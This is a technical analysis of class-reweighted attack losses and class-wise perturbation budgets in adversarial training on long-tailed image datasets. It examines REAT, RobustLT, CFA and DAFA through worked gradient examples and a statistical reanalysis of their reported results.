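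A class weight can also change the attack when it multiplies only one of several terms in the attack loss. Suppose that at some pixel the cross-entropy has a gradient of 1 and a second term has a gradient of −0.5. Without weights, the sum is 0.5 and the attack increases the pixel value. With the truck weight on the cross-entropy, the sum is 3.07 and the attack still increases the value, but with the airplane weight the sum is −0.43 and the attack decreases it. REAT's attack loss has only one term, so the RBL weights don't have this effect. If the loss also included TAIL, they could change the direction in which the attack moves a pixel.

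### Putting class weights inside the softmax

To steer an attack towards chosen classes, the class factors need to act on the wrong classes separately. One way is to multiply each class's term in the softmax by a positive factor $a_i$:

$$\ell_a = -\log \frac{a_y\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_i a_i\, e^{z_i}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_a}{\partial z_i} = q_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y], \qquad q_i = \frac{a_i\, p_i}{\sum_j a_j\, p_j}$$

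$\mathbb{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If all the factors $a_i$ are equal, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. If $a_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the training data, the loss is balanced softmax. The attack raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to $q_i$, so the factors change the ratio between the increases for two wrong classes $i$ and $j$ from $p_i/p_j$ to $(a_i/a_j)(p_i/p_j)$. An outside weight multiplies both increases by the same number, so it cannot change their ratio.

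In an example with three classes, the head, body and tail classes have 90%, 9% and 1% of the training data. The model gives an image from the body class probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the plain gradient with respect to the logits is (0.5, −0.8, 0.3). Putting the class shares inside the softmax multiplies these probabilities by the shares, which gives $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, $0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.018$ and $0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.003$. Dividing by their sum, 0.471, and subtracting 1 for the true class gives a gradient of about (0.96, −0.96, 0.01). With the inverse shares, the same calculation gives about (0.02, −0.93, 0.92).

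The table applies these gradients to two invented pixels. Brightening either pixel raises the head logit by one unit and leaves the body logit unchanged. It lowers the tail logit by one unit for pixel A and by two units for pixel B.

| Attack loss | Gradient for head, body, tail | Gradient at pixel A | Gradient at pixel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.5, −0.8, 0.3 | 0.2 (brighten) | −0.1 (darken) |
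| Cross-entropy times 10 | 5, −8, 3 | 2 (brighten) | −1 (darken) |
| Class shares inside the softmax | 0.96, −0.96, 0.01 | 0.95 (brighten) | 0.94 (brighten) |
| Inverse shares inside the softmax | 0.02, −0.93, 0.92 | −0.90 (darken) | −1.81 (darken) |

Multiplying the loss by 10 does not change the direction of the step at pixel A or pixel B. Putting the class shares inside the softmax reverses the step at pixel B, which now raises the head logit relative to the tail logit. Using the inverse shares instead reverses the step at pixel A in favour of the tail.

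Using balanced softmax as the attack loss therefore pushes images harder towards the common classes, increasing the skew that REAT sets out to reduce. In the earlier example, cross-entropy pulled the truck image 30 times as strongly towards "airplane" as towards "ship". Weighting the softmax terms by class size (5,000 for "airplane" and 154 for "ship") raises that ratio to nearly 1,000. Weighting them by the inverse sizes lowers it to about 0.9, so the two classes pull almost equally.

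Balanced softmax helps the rare classes in training but works against them in the attack. During training, the model compensates for the added terms by raising the logits of rare classes. The attack holds the model fixed, so the added terms send more of the perturbation towards the head classes. For a model trained with balanced softmax, cross-entropy on the raw logits already attacks the classes more evenly.

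With only two classes, factors inside the softmax change the gradient's length but not its direction, because the gradient always points from the true class to the only wrong class.

Multiplying the logits changes the attack considerably, but it doesn't let the designer choose which classes to favour. To test RoBal, whose classification layer produces very small gradients, Li and colleagues multiplied the logits by 10 when generating adversarial examples. RoBal's accuracy under 20-step PGD at ratio 50 fell from 38.46% to 33.54%. In the three-class example, multiplying the loss by 10 leaves the ratio of head to tail at 5 to 3, while multiplying the logits by 10 raises it to about 165 to 1. The attack then concentrates on whichever wrong class is already the most likely.

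### The attack losses that REAT's authors compared

Li and colleagues trained models with five class-dependent attack losses, keeping balanced softmax as the training loss. They give a formula only for RBL and name and cite the other four, so the classification below assumes that each loss has its usual form.

| Attack loss | Where the class factor enters | Effect on signed PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
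| Inverse frequency | multiplies the loss | none |
| Smoothed inverse frequency | multiplies the loss | none |
| Original effective number | multiplies the loss | none |
| RBL | multiplies the loss | none |
| Balanced softmax | inside the softmax | redirects towards common classes |

The balanced softmax entry is the least certain because Li and colleagues call it "Balanced Softmax ReWeight", which could also mean a multiplier derived from balanced softmax. Such a multiplier would not change the attack either. None of the five, in its usual form, redirects the attack towards rare classes. Putting inverse class shares inside the softmax would do that, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

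On this reading, the four multipliers and plain cross-entropy are the same attack, and any differences between their scores come from chance or a code detail. The reported scores are consistent with this. The balanced softmax attack is the exception, with the highest clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under PGD, although its accuracy under AutoAttack is in the middle of the group.

Yue and colleagues retrained REAT with the official code for 100 epochs instead of 80. It reached 31.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, while adversarial training with balanced softmax alone reached 31.78%. Over five repetitions, the balanced softmax method averaged 31.65% with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so chance alone can produce differences of half a point. The near-equal scores are what we would expect if RBL had no effect, but they are weak evidence, because REAT also includes TAIL and noise of that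 size could hide a small real effect.

The main evidence that a class weight does change the attack is a count of predicted labels. Li and colleagues report that RBL, combined with training losses for imbalanced data, led the model to assign five times as many adversarial examples to tail classes. If they mean an increase over plain adversarial training, the training loss could account for it. Balanced softmax raises the logits of rare classes, so the model will assign more images to those classes, adversarial or not, even if the attack is unchanged. Crediting the increase to RBL would require a comparison in which only the attack loss differs.

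### An experiment that would settle it

The cleanest test is to attack one batch of images twice with the same random seed, once with RBL's weights and once with every weight set to 1, and compare the two sets of perturbations pixel by pixel. Both attacks use the same saved model from the middle of a REAT run, so the test needs no further training. Li and colleagues report no such comparison.

In evaluation mode, the perturbations should agree except at a few pixels where the gradient is almost zero and a rounding error can flip its sign. Weights that are powers of two, such as 4 and 1/4, would remove these exceptions, because computers can multiply by them without rounding unless the numbers become extremely small. Repeating the test in training mode would measure the coupling through batch normalisation. The test should also include balanced softmax and its inverse as checks. Both should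 change the perturbations, with balanced softmax sending more images to the head and its inverse sending more to the tail.

Comparing two finished models would be less informative, even with the same seed. One flipped pixel slightly changes the next update, and over 80 epochs such changes can grow until the models differ as much as two runs with different seeds. If the perturbations from a single saved model differ by more than rounding in evaluation mode, the released code must compute something other than the loss printed in the paper.

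## What did re-weighting the attack gain, and what did it cost?

If RBL leaves the perturbations unchanged, models trained with it should do about as well as models trained with the ordinary attack. Li and colleagues report one direct comparison, in which RBL gained half a point of robust accuracy, less than the uncertainty in the scores. The full REAT method gained nearly a point. When other groups retrained REAT, some found a smaller gain and others found a small loss.

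### The experiments

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, the thinned version of a similar dataset with 100 classes. They repeated one setting on each dataset with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. The baseline was ten-step PGD training with cross-entropy as the attack loss and balanced softmax as the training loss. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds, and the scores below are means, with standard errors in parentheses.

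They kept the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) with the highest test-set robustness from each run. Choosing a model using the test images makes its score somewhat too high. A held-out validation set would avoid this, but at an imbalance ratio of 50 it would have to take some of the 100 truck images.

The choice of checkpoint matters a lot because of robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images falls late in training while the model keeps improving on its training examples. When Yue and colleagues retrained REAT, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.6 points lower at the last checkpoint than at the best one on ResNet-18, and 6.5 points lower on WideResNet-34-10. By comparison, each change of attack loss in the REAT paper moved robust accuracy by less than one point.

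### The attack loss by itself

The main ablation uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50. Every row trains with balanced softmax loss, and only the last row adds the feature penalty, TAIL.

| Attack loss | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 66.99% (0.17) | 35.23% (0.45) | 31.15% (0.49) |
| Inverse frequency | 66.82% (0.40) | 35.80% (0.05) | 31.40% (0.31) |
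| Smoothed inverse frequency | 67.28% (0.63) | 35.83% (0.35) | 31.50% (0.67) |
| Original effective number | 66.53% (0.91) | 35.26% (0.14) | 31.05% (0.13) |
| Balanced softmax | 67.98% (0.09) | 34.65% (0.30) | 31.36% (0.40) |
| RBL | 67.46% (0.65) | 35.59% (0.18) | 31.68% (0.33) |
| RBL, with TAIL in the training loss | 67.33% (0.45) | 36.20% (0.06) | 32.08% (0.12) |

Replacing cross-entropy with RBL raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.53 points and clean accuracy by 0.47. The AutoAttack gain is smaller than its standard error, which is $\sqrt{0.49^2 + 0.33^2} \approx 0.59$ points. With only three runs in each group, a difference must reach about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.6 points, to be significant at the 5% level. The experiment was therefore too small to detect a half-point gain, and its result is compatible with anything from a one-point loss to a two-point gain, including no effect.

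Adding TAIL brought the total gain under AutoAttack to 0.93 points, with a standard error of 0.50. This is stronger evidence but still falls short of the same threshold. We can also infer little about the attack from it, because TAIL is part of the training loss. The table has no row for TAIL with the ordinary cross-entropy attack, which is needed to separate the effects of the two components. If RBL has no effect, that row would also be near 32.08%, and the entire gain would come from TAIL.

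The other rows allow a rough check on whether the multipliers have any effect. If the three other multipliers and RBL all produce the same attack as cross-entropy, the five rows amount to fifteen runs of one method. Based on the reported standard errors, the five AutoAttack means would then have a standard deviation of about 0.43 points by chance alone. Their actual standard deviation is 0.26 points, so the five attack losses differ no more than repeated runs of a single loss would.

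This weakens one of the paper's arguments for RBL. Li and colleagues write that the original effective number gives "much lower performance" than their version, and they attribute the difference to RBL adapting to the model's predictions. When TAIL is left out of both, the difference is 0.63 points under AutoAttack and 0.33 under PGD, which chance alone could explain.

Using balanced softmax in the attack raised clean accuracy by 0.99 points, about five standard errors, while accuracy under PGD fell by 0.58 points, about one standard error. The clean gain is the clearest difference from the baseline in the table, and it comes from the only attack loss that, in its usual form, changes the perturbations. Clean accuracy probably rose because those perturbations no longer maximise ordinary cross-entropy, so the model trains against a somewhat weaker attack and loses less clean accuracy. However,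 the standard error of 0.09 comes from three runs whose results may have been close by chance. The loss of robustness may not be real, since accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly.

The choice of training loss mattered far more than REAT did. Li and colleagues also tried the full REAT method with three other losses for imbalanced data: focal loss, which gives less weight to images the model already classifies confidently; effective-number weights; and a loss that enforces larger margins for rare classes. REAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.23, 0.43 and 0.17 points, respectively. Even with REAT, none of the three exceeded 28.7%, while balanced softmax with the ordinary attack reached 31.15%.

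### Other imbalance ratios, datasets and networks

For the remaining settings, Li and colleagues tested only the full method, with both RBL and TAIL. They treat the scores from balanced training sets of the same total size as an experimental upper bound for training on the long-tailed data. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. "Share of gap closed" is REAT's gain over the baseline under AutoAttack, divided by the difference between the balanced-set and baseline scores.

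| Dataset and network | Imbalance ratio | Baseline, AutoAttack | REAT, AutoAttack | Balanced set, AutoAttack | Share of gap closed | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ResNet-18 | 10 | 38.81% | 39.25% | 41.50% | 16% | −0.07 |
| | 20 | 36.18% | 36.53% | 40.01% | 9% | +0.42 |
| | 50 | 31.15% | 32.08% | 37.75% | 14% | +0.34 |
| | 100 | 28.60% | 28.90% | 37.24% | 3% | +1.22 |
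| CIFAR-10-LT, WideResNet-28-10 | 50 | 32.84% | 33.37% | 39.86% | 8% | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet-18 | 10 | 16.21% | 16.58% | 17.44% | 30% | −0.02 |
| | 20 | 14.17% | 14.45% | 15.80% | 17% | −0.47 |
| | 50 | 12.10% | 12.32% | 14.54% | 9% | −0.27 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | 18.32% | 18.35% | 19.58% | 2% | −0.08 |

REAT is ahead under AutoAttack in all nine settings, by 0.38 points on average. No single gain is convincing, but if REAT had no effect, all nine results would go in the same direction only about once in 256 tries. So the method as a whole probably helps a little under the paper's conditions. Whether RBL contributes is unknown, since only the setting at ratio 50 has a row without TAIL. That setting also shows the largest gain.

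Re-weighting the attack does little harm to clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10-LT, clean accuracy mostly rises. On CIFAR-100-LT, it is unchanged or slightly lower in every case, and the largest drop, 0.47 points at ratio 20, is less than one standard error.

At ratio 50, a ResNet-18 trained on the balanced set, which has about 1,400 images per class, is 6.60 points more robust than the baseline. REAT recovers 0.93 of those points, or 14%, and RBL without TAIL recovers 8%. At ratio 100, where imbalance does the most damage, REAT recovers only 3% of the gap. A better training method could raise the results on either dataset, so the balanced score is not a strict limit, but it shows how much of the problem remains after re-balancing the attack. Li and colleagues conclude that the tail classes have too few images for a highly robust model.

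REAT's small advantage does not carry over reliably to attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, a kind the CIFAR-10-LT models had not trained against. Under 20-step PGD with this limit, REAT gained 0.70 points at ratio 50, was level at ratio 20, and lost 0.10 and 0.28 points at ratios 10 and 100.

The largest improvement in the paper is on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. REAT reached 43.09% clean accuracy and 30.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.29% and 28.73% for PGD training. The paper reports no standard errors for these figures, and the attack budget is 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. The imbalance is also milder than the ratio of 100 suggests. Class sizes fall linearly from 500 images to 5, so the middle class has half as many images as the largest, whereas a middle class in CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 50 has about a seventh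 as many as the largest class there.

A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues do not state which training loss the Tiny-ImageNet baseline used. If it was ordinary cross-entropy, the comparison mixes the effect of REAT with that of balanced softmax. On CIFAR-10-LT, switching from cross-entropy to balanced softmax raised their model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.71% to 31.15%, with no change to the attack used in training. The same switch could account for the whole two-point gain on Tiny-ImageNet.

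### What happened to the rare classes

All the scores so far are averages over every class. Li and colleagues don't report tail accuracy with and without RBL, which is surprising for a method designed for the tail. Their charts of accuracy by class compare REAT with RoBal, and they point out an advantage on the middle classes. A half-point gain in the average could come from a larger gain on trucks and a loss on airplanes, or the reverse.

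The closest the paper comes to a result on rare classes is a reported fivefold rise in adversarial examples that the model assigns to tail classes. The change of training loss could explain that rise without RBL. The paper's charts of predicted labels cover plain adversarial training, RoBal and REAT, but not balanced softmax with the ordinary attack, so they don't isolate the effect of RBL.

A fivefold rise in tail predictions would not establish a robustness gain, because Li and colleagues count correct and incorrect predictions together. The model could be predicting "truck" more often because it recognises more trucks under attack, or because it mistakes more cars for trucks.

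### Training time

On one V100 graphics card, an epoch on CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 50 took 54 seconds with REAT and 46 seconds with the baseline. REAT therefore added about eleven minutes over 80 epochs. The overhead was 12% on CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 100, and on CIFAR-100-LT it was 42% at ratio 20 and 24% at ratio 50.

Li and colleagues do not report how much of the extra training time comes from each component, but most of it probably comes from TAIL. RBL only counts predictions and multiplies each loss by a number, whereas TAIL compares every tail example in a batch with all the others. The timings fit this explanation, because within each dataset the extra time rises almost in proportion to the number of tail images. On CIFAR-100-LT, REAT added 22 seconds per epoch at ratio 20, with about 1,460 tail images, and 10 seconds at ratio 50, with about 700. On CIFAR-10-LT, it added 8 seconds at ratio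 50, with about 860 tail images, and 5 seconds at ratio 100, with about 500.

### Reruns by other groups

Yue and colleagues compared REAT with plain balanced softmax on CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 50. In their main results table, ResNet-18 reached 32.20% accuracy under AutoAttack with REAT, not the 31.77% given earlier, and 31.78% with balanced softmax. This 0.42-point gain is within the variation they found between repeated runs of balanced softmax, and clean accuracy was 1.5 points lower with REAT. On WideResNet-34-10, REAT was 0.40 points ahead under AutoAttack, with equal clean accuracy.

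Those figures are from the best checkpoints. At the end of training, REAT's lead on ResNet-18 was larger, 28.61% against 26.97%. This may be because REAT reduces robust overfitting, which a penalty on the features could plausibly do, but on the wider network the lead at the end was only 0.21 points. The table has no error bars for these results.

A more recent comparison is less favourable to REAT. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that penalises confusions between particular pairs of classes, and compares it with methods including REAT and balanced softmax. The paper measures robust accuracy with 20-step PGD and reports no error bars. The table below compares the three groups' results on CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 50 under the same attack.

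| Who trained the models | Network | REAT, PGD | Balanced softmax, PGD | Difference | Difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 36.20% | 35.23% | +0.97 | +0.34 |
| | WideResNet-28-10 | 36.53% | 35.93% | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Yue and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 35.83% | 35.27% | +0.56 | −1.51 |
| | WideResNet-34-10 | 35.94% | 35.60% | +0.34 | −0.03 |
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 31.41% | 31.98% | −0.57 | −0.45 |
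| | PreActResNet | 32.26% | 32.15% | +0.11 | +0.40 |
| | WideResNet | 30.19% | 30.64% | −0.45 | −0.28 |

The REAT paper reports the largest gains. In the five reruns by others, the average difference in accuracy under PGD is almost exactly zero, and REAT loses about 0.4 points of clean accuracy. These are single runs with different training schedules, so they can't rule out a gain of a few tenths of a point, but they give little reason to expect one.

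Both methods score about three to six points lower in Zhao and colleagues' experiments than in the other two groups'. One possible reason is that Zhao's group tested the final model after 110 epochs instead of the best checkpoint. Robust overfitting would then lower both scores, and the comparison would be closer to what someone would get by training for a fixed time.

The balanced softmax row very probably doesn't include the extra data augmentation that Yue and colleagues recommend, such as random changes of colour and shape, which would have made the comparison unfair. Zhao and colleagues define the row only by its loss formula and mention no augmentation. Its clean accuracy on WideResNet is 67.65%, while Zhang and colleagues report 77.09% for balanced softmax with augmentation on a WideResNet at the same imbalance ratio.

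For the same reason, we can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' results how REAT compares with balanced softmax. On the tail classes of CIFAR-100-LT, they report robust accuracies of 14.47% for REAT and 18.79% for balanced softmax, each with a spread of about 0.25 points. Only the balanced softmax method has the augmentation built in, so the four-point difference may come entirely from the augmentation rather than from the attack or the loss.

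The original paper does not compare accuracy on the tail classes, but Zhao and colleagues do, counting the 80% of classes with the fewest images as the tail. On CIFAR-10-LT with ResNet-18, REAT had 21.91% robust accuracy on the tail and balanced softmax had 22.75%. The study covers three networks on three datasets, but one of the nine comparisons is unusable. For WideResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, all four balanced softmax figures are identical to those for PGD training with RobustLT, which looks like a copying error. Across the other eight comparisons, REAT's tail accuracy was 0.3 points lower on average, and balanced softmax was ahead in six.

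## Should rare classes be attacked with larger perturbations?

Taking the sign in the PGD step cancels a class weight but not a change to the perturbation budget. In RobustLT, Zhang and colleagues give each class its own budget during training, smallest for the most common class and largest for the rarest, and raise all the budgets gradually from zero. They call the method RAIL in the abstract on the conference website.

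Larger budgets are meant to move the decision boundary. A model trained on truck images perturbed by up to 13/255 learns to predict "truck" over a wider region around each image. If airplanes get only 6/255, the boundary between the two classes should move away from the trucks. At test time, the attack uses the same 8/255 budget for every class.

### The budget formula

Let $K_y$ be the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$. At an imbalance ratio of 50, it is 1 for airplanes and 50 for trucks. RobustLT sets the budget of class $y$ to

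$$\epsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon + \alpha\, \frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the usual 8/255 and $P(y')$ is the share of class $y'$ in the training data. The setting $\alpha$ controls how uneven the budgets are. At 0, every class gets 8/255, and at 1 the attack leaves the largest class alone. Zhang and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.3$ on CIFAR-10-LT.

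At ratio 50, the sum in the denominator is about 0.652. For airplanes the second term is zero, so their budget is $0.7 \times 8 = 5.6$ (in units of 1/255). For trucks, $\sqrt{\log 50}$ is about 1.978, and the budget is $(0.7 + 0.3 \times 1.978 / 0.652) \times 8 \approx 12.9$. The same calculation gives the other classes:

| Class | Training images | Training budget, in 255ths |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 5,000 | 5.6 |
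| Automobile | 3,237 | 8.0 |
| Bird | 2,096 | 9.0 |
| Cat | 1,357 | 9.8 |
| Deer | 879 | 10.5 |
| Dog | 569 | 11.0 |
| Frog | 368 | 11.5 |
| Horse | 239 | 12.0 |
| Ship | 154 | 12.5 |
| Truck | 100 | 12.9 |

The PGD step size grows in proportion to the budget, so each step changes a pixel by 3.2/255 in a truck image and by 1.4/255 in an airplane image. Airplane is the only class whose training attack is weaker than its test attack.

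The formula depends only on class size. Cats, which Yue and colleagues found to be the least robust class on long-tailed CIFAR-10, get a smaller perturbation budget than six other classes.

The imbalance ratio also affects the budgets less than one would expect from the square root in the formula. In a dataset thinned in the standard way, $\log K_y$ is a fixed fraction of $\log K$ for each class, so $\sqrt{\log K}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. The ratio then affects the budgets only through the class shares $P(y')$. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the truck budget is 11.0/255 at ratio 10 and 13.8/255 at ratio 100, while airplanes stay at 5.6/255. Even at a ratio of 1.01, where the classes are practically equal in size, airplanes would get 5.6/255 and trucks 9.3/255. The user therefore has to lower $\alpha$ to even out the budgets as the imbalance disappears.

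### What the average budget controls

The denominator in the formula keeps the average budget over all training images at exactly 8/255. Zhang and colleagues constrain the average because they wanted to keep the perturbed data within a fixed infinity-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$, of the original data. $W_\infty$ is the longest distance within any pair when the points of the two distributions are paired to make that longest distance as short as possible. They state that $W_\infty$ is at most the average perturbation.

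This bound fails in general. Suppose half the points lie in one place and half in another, far away, and an attack moves the first half by 1 and the second half by 0. The average movement is 0.5, but every pairing leaves some points at least 1 from their partners, so $W_\infty$ is 1. The average movement is an upper bound on $W_1$, which averages the distances between paired points instead of taking the longest. For $W_\infty$, the safe bound is the largest budget, which here is the trucks' 12.9/255.

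The constraint fixes the average attack strength over the long-tailed training set. Because airplanes make up 36% of the images, a small cut in their perturbation budget allows large increases for other classes. The increase for trucks uses only about 4% of the total taken from airplanes.

The balanced test set counts each class equally, and the equally weighted average of the ten class budgets is 10.3/255. By that average, RobustLT trains against a considerably stronger attack than the standard one. Some of its gain in tail robustness could come from that extra strength and not from varying the budget between classes. Training every class at about 10/255 would be a useful control, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

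### The two-class model behind the square root

Zhang and colleagues derive their rule from a simple model in which a common class, labelled +1, is $K$ times as frequent as a rare class, labelled −1. Each input is a list of features with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Robust features have mean $+\mu_1$ in the common class and $-\mu_1$ in the rare one. Non-robust features have means of smaller magnitude, $\pm\mu_2$. A perturbation of size between $\mu_2$ and $\mu_1$ can reverse the sign of a non-robust feature's mean but not that of a robust feature.

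The classifier is linear. It adds up the features with non-negative weights $w$, adds a bias term $b$, and predicts the common class if the result is positive. Two facts about this model matter for the method:

- If all training budgets lie between $\mu_2$ and $\mu_1$, training shifts weight from the non-robust features to the robust ones, which makes both classes more robust.
- The two classes are mirror images except for their frequency, so any difference in their error rates comes from $b$. If $b$ is positive, the rare class has the higher error rate, both with and without an attack. If $b$ is zero, the rates are equal.

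The remaining question is which budgets make training settle on $b = 0$. Let $L$ be the sum of the weights and $A$ the average of the feature means under those weights. An attack with budget $\epsilon_y$ moves every feature against the true class, so the perturbed examples of class $y$ lie at an average distance of $L(A - \epsilon_y)$ from a boundary at zero. Training minimises the total number of errors. At the best boundary, a tiny shift must therefore lose as many examples of one class as it wins of the other, or

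$$K\, e^{-L^2(A-\epsilon_{+})^2 / 2\sigma^2} = e^{-L^2(A-\epsilon_{-})^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

With equal budgets, this holds only if $K = 1$. On imbalanced data, the common class has more examples near the boundary and pushes it towards the rare class. A larger budget for the rare class brings its perturbed examples closer to the boundary, until there are enough of them to push back equally. Taking logarithms and solving gives

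$$\epsilon_{-} = A - \sqrt{(A-\epsilon_{+})^2 - \frac{2\sigma^2 \log K}{L^2}}$$

From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra budget $\epsilon_{-} - \epsilon_{+}$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$. Their derivation shows only that it lies between zero and $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{\log K}/L$. When the term with $\log K$ is small compared with $(A-\epsilon_{+})^2$, the extra budget is close to $\sigma^2 \log K / (L^2 (A - \epsilon_{+}))$, which is proportional to $\log K$. For example, when $A - \epsilon_{+} = 5$ and $\sigma/L = 1$, the exact extra budget more than doubles from 0.48 at $K = 10$ to 1.03 at $K = 100$, whereas it would increase by only 41% if it were proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$.

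Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the square root depends on linear classifiers and Gaussian data, and say the main lesson is that rarer classes need larger budgets. The exact formula supports this weaker claim, although the square root is not exact even in their model.

They also claim that suitable budgets can always achieve both robustness and balance. This holds only if $A - \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{\log K}/L$ is larger than $\mu_2$, which their proof assumes. The condition is easy to meet when $L$ is large, as it can be with many features, but it can fail when the data are noisy and extremely imbalanced.

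A more serious limit is that, in this model, imbalance harms the classifier only through the offset $b$. Balanced softmax aims to remove this kind of offset through the training loss. If it succeeded completely, the effective $K$ would be 1, and a larger budget for the rare class would push the boundary too far and harm the common class. The theory therefore supports using class-wise budgets with plain adversarial training but not on top of balanced softmax. In practice, balanced softmax leaves a large gap between head and tail, and RobustLT improves it substantially, which the two-class model cannot explain.

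### The case for the opposite design

Wei, Wang and colleagues had already varied the budget by class in 2023, in the opposite direction. Their method, Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training (CFA), addresses differences in robustness on balanced data. Zhao and colleagues give its budget as

$$\epsilon_c = (\lambda_1 + r_c)\,\epsilon$$

where $r_c$ is the current robust accuracy of class $c$ and $\lambda_1$ is a constant. According to *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), CFA measures this accuracy on a validation set. A class that already resists the attack well gets a larger budget, and a weak class gets a smaller one.

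On long-tailed data, CFA would give larger perturbations to the head classes. Plain adversarial training at an imbalance ratio of 100 leaves the two largest classes with about 82% robust accuracy and the other eight with 11%. With an illustrative $\lambda_1$ of 0.5, CFA would give the two largest classes perturbation budgets of about 10.6/255 and the other eight 4.9/255 on average. In the two-class model, these budgets would worsen the bias.

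The argument for CFA's direction is that stronger adversarial training may not help a weak class. TRADES includes a term, weighted by $\beta$, that penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its perturbed version. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the CFA study found that a large $\beta$ for the worst class can lower average clean accuracy without making that class more robust, and DAFA's own experiments gave the same result. The same reasoning could apply to perturbation budgets. If a model already misclassifies most cats at 8/255, raising the limit to 12/255 mainly produces examples that it cannot learn, whereas an easy class has room to improve.

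Lee and colleagues nevertheless give hard classes larger budgets, because they expect the budget to shift the decision boundary. To test this, they trained three classifiers to separate birds from cats, each with a different pair of budgets, and attacked all three with a budget of 6. When the training budgets were equal, the two classes did about equally well. When the budgets differed, the class with the larger one had higher accuracy, both clean and under attack. This is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism RobustLT relies on, though it comes from two balanced classes.

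Their method, Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial training (DAFA), also accounts for similarity between classes. On balanced CIFAR-10, the model mostly mistakes perturbed cats for dogs and other similar animals, not for the easiest classes. Lee and colleagues therefore take perturbation budget mainly from classes similar to a hard class. After 70 epochs of ordinary training, they record the average probability $p_i(j)$ that the model gives to class $j$ on images of class $i$. Every class starts with a weight of 1. For each pair in which $i$ is the harder class, they move $\lambda\, p_i(j)\, p_j(j)$ from the weight of $j$ to the weight of $i$, where $\lambda$ sets the scale. Each class's budget is its resulting weight times $\epsilon$.

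Suppose the model assigns the dog class an average probability of 0.25 on cat images and 0.4 on dog images. With $\lambda = 1$, the transfer is $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$, so cats gain 0.8/255 and dogs lose the same amount. If the model assigns the truck class an average probability of only 0.03 on cat images and 0.7 on truck images, the transfer from trucks to cats is about 0.02.

DAFA uses the same weights in its training loss, and Lee and colleagues tested the two parts separately with TRADES on balanced CIFAR-10:

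| Method | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.80% | 21.31% |
| with DAFA's budgets only | 49.51% | 23.64% |
| with DAFA's loss weights only | 49.41% | 28.10% |
| with both | 49.05% | 30.53% |
| with CFA | 50.78% | 27.62% |

In DAFA, larger perturbation budgets for hard classes raised worst-class accuracy by 2.3 points, with standard deviations of about one point on each score. The loss weights raised it by 6.8 points, so most of DAFA's benefit comes from the training loss.

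CFA also improved the worst class, but its budgets may not be the reason, because it also changes the regularisation strength. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) notes that it also alters how training averages the model's weights over time. When Lee and colleagues added weight averaging to DAFA, its average robustness became comparable to CFA's, and its worst-class robustness remained well above CFA's. On STL-10, another ten-class photograph dataset, CFA left worst-class robustness almost unchanged (7.69% against 7.73%), while DAFA raised it to 10.73%.

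The two sides are also partly solving different problems. On balanced data, a class is weak because it resembles others, so a larger perturbation may push its examples into a neighbouring class. In a long-tailed dataset, the truck class is weak largely because the model has seen few trucks, so its boundary has room to move outwards. The case for larger perturbations is therefore stronger for rare classes than for intrinsically difficult ones, and CIFAR-10-LT contains both.

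### RobustLT on six training methods

Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to six methods: plain adversarial training, AWP, RoBal, REAT, balanced softmax with data augmentation, and TAET. TAET trains first with ordinary cross-entropy and then with a loss that evens out the classes. The table shows results for a WRN-28-10 network on CIFAR-10-LT, with and without RobustLT. The tail is the eight rarest classes, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

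| Base method | Tail robust, ratio 10 | Tail robust, ratio 100 | Clean, ratio 10 | Clean, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 24.45% → 28.14% | 10.87% → 13.73% | 74.31% → 78.07% | 51.01% → 53.12% |
| AWP | 26.08% → 27.73% | 11.74% → 13.02% | 76.01% → 81.04% | 52.24% → 56.67% |
| RoBal | 30.26% → 36.80% | 18.45% → 26.89% | 77.99% → 82.32% | 69.42% → 68.74% |
| REAT | 27.57% → 32.17% | 14.31% → 21.17% | 77.76% → 80.45% | 64.88% → 67.71% |
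| Balanced softmax with augmentation | 39.86% → 44.43% | 26.39% → 32.28% | 83.47% → 83.63% | 75.08% → 73.54% |
| TAET | 37.55% → 39.84% | 20.28% → 24.45% | 77.96% → 79.08% | 57.89% → 62.02% |

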